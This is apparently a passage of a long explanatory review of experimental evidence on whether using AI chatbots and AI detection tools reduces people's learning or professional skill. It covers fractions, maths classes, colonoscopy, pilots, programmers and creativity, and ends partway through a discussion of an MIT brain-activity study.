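Both groups had the same fixed pay and the same skip button, so these can't explain the gaps by themselves. But people with nothing to gain from a correct answer may give up more readily than they would at work or in an exam, and AI may affect persistence less when the result matters. People also took the test immediately after losing the AI, so some may simply have been annoyed. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

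### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the AI for answers.

| Use of AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

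The researchers randomly assigned people to have AI or not, but those who had it chose for themselves how to use it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that answers do harm and hints don't. People who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions, or in more of a hurry, from the start.

The last two rows suggest that the groups did differ in some such way. Almost no one in either row used AI, yet those who had access to it but didn't use it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who never had access. Access alone is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, to begin with. If so, the people who asked the AI for answers were probably weaker or less motivated than average.

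Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start. This is weak evidence that the groups were comparable, because three easy problems can't distinguish people who are competent at fractions from people who are excellent. Hardly anyone skipped them, so they also reveal little about who would give up on harder ones. People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start, but two of the three final problems were harder than anything in the first set, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a loss of ability.

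Kumar and colleagues randomly gave people either hints or answers to word puzzles, and the hints did more harm than the answers, which is another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues themselves say the pattern in their data isn't necessarily causal.

### Why might people give up sooner?

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that people's sense of how long a task should take shifts. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement and stop noticing it. A fraction problem that takes two minutes by hand may seem slow to someone who has just finished a dozen with AI in a few seconds each. The effect could reinforce itself, because the more laborious unaided work feels, the more tempting it is to ask the AI again.

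The second mechanism concerns what people know about their own ability. Someone who solves a hard problem unaided learns a method and also learns that they can solve similar problems. A person who has copied 12 answers doesn't have that evidence, so when the next problem looks difficult, they have less reason to believe that another minute of effort will help.

Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Researchers could test the first by asking people how long they expect each problem to take. If it is right, people should also skip fewer problems after doing a few more without the AI, as their expectations readjust. If the second is right, telling people how well they did on the opening problems should help them persist.

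A simpler explanation is that people who used AI skip more problems because they have practised less and so find them harder. The extra skipping would then be another result of missed practice and would not be separate evidence about motivation. A study could test this by having one group do fractions with AI and another without it, then comparing how often each group gives up on an unrelated task that neither has practised, such as anagrams.

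### A chatbot in maths lessons

The best-known evidence from a real school is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The study involved nearly 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 17 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. A teacher went over a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Every exam problem was similar in concept to a practice problem.

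The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some used their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, instructed to help solve the problem. The rest had a guided tutor, also based on GPT-4. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and directed it to give hints but never the full answer.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books-only group. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind these percentages. The table converts them to a 100-point scale, where the score for each tool is the books-only average plus the tool's estimated effect.

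| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17% drop is therefore about 5 points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation. That is close to the effect Liu and colleagues found in their second fractions experiment.

The study shows that students learned less from an hour and a half of class than they would have without the chatbot, which is evidence of missed practice, or partial never-skilling. It can't show that anyone's ability fell, because the students were still learning these topics and weren't tested on the same material beforehand. Reduced effort is a less likely explanation here than in the online experiments, because the exam counted towards students' grades.

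The plain GPT-4 chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to these problems, so it may also have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing its error rate on each practice problem with students' results on the matching exam problem. Where the chatbot often used a wrong method, students did worse in practice, but they did not lose significantly more marks on the exam. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice marks about as much as its wrong methods did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Both results suggest that many students were copying, as does the fact that the most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer.

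A more accurate chatbot wouldn't remove this problem. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 had the correct solutions, and people who had used it still did worse afterwards. Students may even copy more from a chatbot they can rely on. The school gave its students another reason to copy by counting the practice problems towards their grades too.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the guided tutor withheld full answers and had correct solutions to work from. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, though the evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. Even so, the tutor did not help students learn more than they did from books. Their practice scores more than doubled, but their exam scores did not change. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school judging these tools by practice work alone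 might have concluded that both had dramatically improved learning.

The students also misjudged their results. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better. This does not fit well with the second mechanism that Liu and colleagues propose for why people give up. Students who had skipped the hard work did misjudge themselves, but they were overconfident, which is not an obvious reason to stop trying.

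The study covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were new to the students. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better AI tutor might have raised exam scores.

### Reading a summary instead of searching

People also use chatbots to learn about a subject when they have no assigned problems to solve. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published as *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search*. They argue that finding sources and putting them together is a large part of how people come to understand a topic, and that a chatbot's summary saves them this work.

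*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the topic with either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote the advice. Because ChatGPT and Google might have supplied different information, the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same findings after a single query, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview on how to lead a healthier life. In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

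People who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more like other people's, and readers were less likely to adopt it. Participants still reported shallower knowledge when the summaries came with links to live web pages.

The second experiment is the most informative because the facts were the same and only the form differed. But the measures of knowledge are indirect. People rated their own learning, and the quality of their advice depends on effort as well as knowledge. Pay did not depend on that quality, so people who found the reading easy may have seen no reason to work hard at the writing. A factual test a few minutes later would have been a better check.

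People who read summaries also spent less time than people who searched, so they may have learned as much per minute. Someone who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes may be happy with that. These experiments are about knowledge that people failed to gain rather than lost, since most participants presumably had little expertise in vegetable gardening to begin with.

### When people learn more with AI

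*The calculator analogy*, by contrast, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which students who used language models generally did better, with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. These averages are evidence of skill only where students took the final test without AI. They also combine results from very different tools. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, note that many experiments use specially designed tutors, whose results are weak evidence about the ordinary chatbots most students have.

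Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US to study either with plain ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or without AI. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words on it. Then they answered five questions with no AI or other help. Correct answers earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

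Students who had been free to use AI got 6.3 percentage points more of the questions right, from a base of 56.3%. That is 0.25 standard deviations, or about a third of a question, and the advantage was still there a week later. They also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

This result conflicts with the Turkish one less than it seems. In Turkey, the chatbot did the same kind of maths that the exam then required. At Middlebury, the test was about the topic, and students mostly used AI to understand it. Of the students allowed to use AI, 44% used it to explain difficult concepts and only 16% to draft text. Students allowed to use AI spent 10% less time drafting than the others and more time reading and looking things up. A chatbot may therefore reduce learning when it does the work that would have prepared students for the test, and increase learning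 when it gives them more time for that work.

That explanation fits the results after the fact, and the two studies also differ in the students' ages, the subject and the rewards. The explanation implies that the Middlebury students should have become slightly worse at writing, because they practised it less. Contractor and Reyes report no such decline. The essays students wrote with AI were longer and plainer, and graders rated them higher. Some of the changes carried over to an essay they wrote without AI a week later. Drafting for a few minutes less in a single session may be too small a change to weaken their writing.

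## Do trained professionals lose skills they already had?

The students and online volunteers in these experiments mostly learned less than they could have. Professionals have more to lose, because many spent years building their skills before AI arrived. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey published in June 2026 said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that only a quarter of 124 specialists using one AI tool worried about overreliance. Both surveys recorded opinions and did not test anyone's skill.

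Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a flexible camera. The AI in these studies marks anything in the live video that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall), rather than writing answers.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change so that the doctors had time to get used to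 the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

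| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the share that found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

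Many people have reported this as a fall of "6%", which makes it sound much smaller than it was. A 6% fall from 28.4% would leave a rate of 26.7%, but the rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about 21% of its original value. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it "a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy", and is presumably also the source of the 6% in the *International AI Safety Report*.

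The missing adenomas seem to have been mostly less dangerous ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062 per colonoscopy). They also found eight cancers, compared with six before. But advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare, so the study could have missed a real change.

### Did AI cause the fall?

After AI was introduced, patients were assigned at random to have it or not. But the comparison that matters here, between patients seen before and after its introduction, was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the difference.

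More of the patients in the second period were men, who have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older, and in more than a third of cases the records didn't give a reason for the colonoscopy.

A larger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and if these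 replaced screening appointments, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than that count did. The waiting lists worry me more, because the patients on them may have differed from earlier patients in ways the records don't show.

AI usually raises detection, yet the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with its help, compared with 28.4% before they had it. After adjustment, this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less careful whether or not they were using AI, with AI making up for only part of the decline. Alternatively, the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI even if the doctors hadn't changed.

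The fall was also very uneven:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, even if nothing else changes. This is a better explanation for why some centres fell more than others than for why all four fell. The result also depends heavily on the five women in the study, who by my calculation account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance.

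I think the study gives a reason to suspect that AI lowered unaided detection, but doesn't show that it did. Budzyń and two of his co-authors take a similar view. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

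### Lost skill or less attention?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Deskilling comes from lack of practice, and these doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

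Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. There is some evidence that AI can change how experts look at images. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening specialists read the same mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, they typically caught 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. They can't have lost their skill for some readings and regained it for others, so they must have been searching differently. In the Polish study, though, the AI was off, so a careless habit would have had to carry over from when it was on.

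Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can count on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, or to deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data show no clear improvement in anything else to support it.

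A missed adenoma has the same consequences for the patient whether the doctor has stopped looking carefully or can no longer recognise one, but the remedies differ. The first doctor may need only a reminder, while the second needs retraining.

### Two studies that found no loss

In a review published in October 2026, Sánchez found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about unaided skill after exposure to AI. At least two other studies had examined the same question by then, and neither found a decline. Sánchez chose studies selectively and screened them alone, which may be why the review missed those two.

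*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
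|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from before they had used it. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than before, and three found them more often.

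These results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that allows for a final rate between about 23% and 31%, so the trial can't rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't help these doctors while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The trial left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in finding them.

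Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear after people stop using the tool.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied three years of colonoscopies at a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. The study compared 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients in the two kinds of room, and covered 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI improved even when working without it, while the weaker ones stayed about the same.

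Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system.

The adenoma detection rate may also be the wrong measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found far more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that AI is unlikely to affect whether a doctor notices a tumour 2 centimetres across. They think it more likely that the patients differed in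 ways the matching did not account for. If so, their other comparisons between the rooms are weaker too.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that considers both the Polish and the Norwegian results, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right to me. The evidence also covers only one visual task. Sánchez points out that an endoscopist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Doctors who rely on chatbots for diagnosis might therefore give up more practice than these endoscopists did, but none of these studies tested that.

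### What happened to pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about its effects on skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants but also applies to cockpits. She argued that designers automate a job because people make mistakes, yet still rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People who only watch lose their skills through lack of practice, and the machine usually fails when something unusual has happened, which is when the job needs more skill than normal. More reliable automation gives operators even less practice, so they need more training.

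Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system had often done the job by hand for years. They could take over from the system because they had skills that the next generation would never acquire. A hospital that tested AI on endoscopists with 28 years' experience could wrongly assume that their successors would cope just as well.

Studies of pilots support part of her argument. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed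 instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

Pilots' manual flying skills can also decline. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, but its results are consistent with skills fading through disuse.

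Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits the definition of deskilling better than the Polish study does, because the accountants had gone years without doing those tasks themselves.

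For chatbot users, the pilots' trouble with thinking is more relevant than their trouble with the controls. An autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but a chatbot user has to notice without an alarm when it's time to take over. Bainbridge's argument matters less where nobody has to take over quickly. For example, an accountant whose software fails can often wait until someone repairs it.

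### Professionals who are still learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied how programmers learn something new, although their experiment is often cited as evidence of deskilling. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that they didn't know. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant. Then everyone took a quiz on what they had learned.

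The engineers who used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, Scientific American reports. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) calls this a "17% reduction", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score. The paper gives the effect size as d = 0.738, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. It also reports that the AI group was not significantly faster, so on average these engineers learned less and saved little or no time.

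They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is a problem for anyone whose job increasingly consists of checking AI-written code.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The researchers studied screen recordings and found that people who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, while those who engaged more with the material as they used it learned more. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, participants chose how to use the AI themselves. Those who delegated may have been less interested in the library to begin with. The same self-selection problem affects the comparison between hints and answers in the fractions experiments.

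The result is evidence of partial never-skilling in people who were already professionals. The engineers hadn't known the library before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and none of this shows that they became worse programmers.

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) also call never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. They are otherwise optimistic about AI, and cite a study in which trainee radiologists made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used it. That result doesn't show how well the trainees would do without AI.

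One small study did test trainees without AI afterwards, and its results were encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists did without AI after training (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Three had trained with AI and three without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

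Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to examine the bowel more thoroughly. That makes sense, because a trainee who sees the AI mark a polyp she has overlooked immediately learns what to look for. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to their training, and there were only six of them, a limitation that having 6,000 patients doesn't fix. If one of the three who trained with AI was a gifted endoscopist, that could account for much of the difference.

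Once the AI was gone, the less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps about as often as they had at the start, on average 17 months earlier, after adjusting for differences between patients. There was no comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI, so it's unclear whether these doctors would have improved without it. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Learning to spot polyps may be unusually easy to combine with AI, since the trainee still sees the whole video and the AI only points to possible polyps. Learning to diagnose is different if the AI supplies the diagnosis. Greengrass argues that doctors build a mental picture of each disease by working out how cases differ, and that they may never form that picture if AI does this work for them. He expects the risk to be greatest in ambiguous cases, because doctors are most likely to ask the AI for help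 with those.

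## How long do the effects last?

Most of the effects described so far appeared within minutes or days of someone using AI. A student who relied on a chatbot loses little if she can catch up in an afternoon, but much more if she is still behind years later. Few researchers have tested people more than a week after they stopped using AI, and those who have ran small studies.

### What proof of a lasting effect requires

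To show that AI has a lasting effect, researchers need to assign people at random to use it or not, wait, and then test everyone without it. Random assignment matters more the longer a study runs, because people who choose to rely on AI for a year probably differ from others in ways that also affect how much they learn. The wait lets researchers distinguish a lasting change from tiredness or annoyance at losing the tool.

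A single delayed test can't show whether an effect is fading. If AI users score 5 points lower after a month, the gap may have shrunk from 20 points or grown from 1. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing at two or more delays.

People who work without AI get more unaided practice, and that alone may keep them ahead of AI users a month later. To find out whether AI does harm beyond the missed practice, researchers need to compare AI users with people who had equally little unaided practice, such as those who spent the time on an unrelated task.

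Three studies address lasting effects most directly. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested students' creativity, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested what students remembered, and *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. The table also includes Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury College, which had a follow-up after a week.

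| Study | People at the start | Assigned at random | Unaided tests after using AI |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 61 | Yes | After 1 day and 24 days |
| Barcaui | 120 | Yes | After 45 days |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 | Yes, but only 18 took the final session | One session |
| Contractor and Reyes | 210 | Yes | The same day and after a week |

None of the four had a comparison group with equally little unaided practice.

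### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues at Peking University, who were not involved in the fractions experiments, recruited students from 31 fields of study. On day 1, everyone worked alone, taking the alternative uses test with a three-minute limit and inventing features for a product such as virtual reality glasses with no time limit. On days 2 to 6, 31 of the students did similar tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-4), while the other 30 kept working alone. On day 7, everyone worked alone again. On day 30, they took one more alternative uses test, about a sponge.

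ChatGPT helped students a great deal while they had it. On day 6, those using it averaged 39.8 for novelty on the uses test, compared with 14.8 for the others. (Raters who didn't know which group a student was in scored each idea, and each student's score was the total.) On day 7, when neither group had ChatGPT, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0. The p-value for that difference was 0.053, so a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if ChatGPT had no effect.

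The students who had used ChatGPT therefore lost nearly all of their advantage, but they did not fall behind the comparison group, which had spent five days practising unaided. These creativity scores don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The experiment could have missed a small deficit, though, because a study of its size has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

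The paper's text and tables give conflicting results for day 30. The text reports no significant difference in novelty, but one table shows a significant difference in favour of the students who had used ChatGPT (p = 0.038). The most likely explanation is that the two results use different scores. Another table gives average novelty scores of 2.56 for the former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the other students, which appear to be scores per idea. The former ChatGPT users also thought of more kinds of use (5.4 against 4.3). Multiplying the two figures for each group gives totals of about 13.8 and 10.2, close to the 3.7-point gap in the significant result. If so, the former ChatGPT users had slightly more ideas, but their ideas were not significantly more novel.

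The day 7 results contain a similar discrepancy. The text reports no significant differences, but a table shows that the former ChatGPT users' product ideas scored higher for usefulness (p = 0.021). The researchers ran eleven such tests on the two unaided days, so one or two significant results could easily occur by chance, and neither of these results suggests that using ChatGPT caused harm.

### Did the students' ideas stay alike?

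The more worrying result concerns homogenization. The table shows the average semantic similarity between answers on the alternative uses test.

| Day | Worked alone throughout | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2 to 6, average (ChatGPT available) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

About three-quarters of the gap disappeared the day after students stopped using ChatGPT. Three weeks later the gap had doubled, which is strange because the effect should have stayed the same or worn off. Each day's test used only one object, and some objects produce more similar answers than others. Among students who always worked alone, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 between days 2 and 6. The sponge used in the later test may have brought out a difference that the day 7 object didn't. Students in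 the ChatGPT group may also have kept using it in their own time.

Liu and colleagues report that the difference on day 30 was highly significant (p ≤ 0.001), but this probably overstates the evidence. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, and a group of 30 contains 435. Each person belongs to about 30 of these pairs, so one student who lists only obvious uses for a sponge raises the similarity of all of them. A standard test that treats the 900 pairs as independent will find significant differences far too easily, because the pairs come from only 61 people. It would be better to shuffle the people between the two groups thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.06.

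Such gaps can be unreliable, as another measure shows. The researchers placed the answers on a two-dimensional map and measured the area of an ellipse fitted to each group's. The areas on day 30 were 0.15 for the ChatGPT group and 0.23 for the other group, consistent with the narrowing, but both were 0.22 on day 7. In the product task on day 1, before anyone had used ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group's area was already smaller, at 0.15 compared with 0.31.

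The experiment therefore gives a reason to look for lasting homogenization, but doesn't establish it. birolbaskan's *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* describes how the paper went viral online with an added claim that people who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the past six months might have suffered permanent harm. An experiment that followed 61 students for 30 days can't show permanent harm, and this one found no harm to their individual creativity.

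The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer gives some support for a lasting effect. In a subset of its studies, people did a new creative task after working with AI, and their answers to it were also more alike than those of people who had never had AI. The two researchers told Dolan that this was "preliminary evidence" of a possible "rub-off" effect, but the analysis drew on only a small group of studies. The new task may come only minutes after the first, so an effect could carry over to it without lasting for weeks.

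The evidence is also inconsistent on whether the effects carry over to unaided work. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who had seen finished AI ideas later produced unaided ideas as varied as other people's.

The effect might last if people misremember where an idea came from. According to Dolan, Cash and colleagues warn in their review that people may remember AI-generated ideas as their own. The garden-centre employee might suggest a beginners' workshop again next spring, believing that she thought of it. If many planners did the same, their ideas would stay alike even after they stopped using chatbots.

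### What students remember after 45 days

Barcaui tested memory after a longer delay. In November 2024, business students learned about artificial intelligence and machine learning. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT as a study aid, with little guidance on how to use it, and the others studied without AI. About 45 days later, they all took a surprise test.

Students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right, compared with 68.5% for the others. Judging from the published test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for this gap of 11 percentage points (d = 0.68) is roughly 4 to 18 points, and only about 85 of the 120 students took the final test. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the true one.

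The surprise test has an advantage over an announced one because students couldn't revise for it. But it is weak evidence of how they would have done in an ordinary exam, for which they could have gone back over what they had forgotten.

Barcaui had predicted that students who used ChatGPT would forget faster. His explanation draws on psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's idea of "desirable difficulties", which holds that some kinds of effort, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it, slow down studying but help people remember longer. A chatbot that explains everything on request may remove that effort.

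One delayed test can't confirm this prediction, because it can't distinguish faster forgetting from weaker learning. The invented scores below show how either one could lead to results close to the actual ones.

| What happened | Group | Score just after studying | Share kept | Score after 45 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned less | ChatGPT | 72 | 80% | 58 |
| | No AI | 86 | 80% | 69 |
| Forgot faster | ChatGPT | 86 | 67% | 58 |
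| | No AI | 86 | 80% | 69 |

A test at the end of the study session would show whether students had learned less, but not whether they would forget faster, so a teacher who relied on it would miss that second harm.

Benefits can also last. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT were still ahead a week later, though a week is much shorter than 45 days.

Records from ordinary schoolwork can cover much longer periods. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems of the kind AI can solve, and their performance on later, supervised questions showed a lasting decline. This analysis is closer to normal use than any of the experiments, and supervision makes it unlikely that students were using AI on the later questions. But the students were not randomly assigned,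 and much else changed in education over those ten years, including disruption from the pandemic. AI would be a more convincing cause if study time held steady on problems it couldn't easily solve. Even then, the simplest explanation for the decline would be that students practised less.

### Brain activity and "cognitive debt"

The essay study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab is much better known than any of these, largely because it recorded brain activity. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, where those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it.

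Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record electrical signals from the brain, then calculated how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, which they called connectivity. They reported that connectivity was weakest in people using ChatGPT, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users did not fully return to the connectivity pattern of unaided writers. The researchers call the supposed build-up of such effects "cognitive debt".

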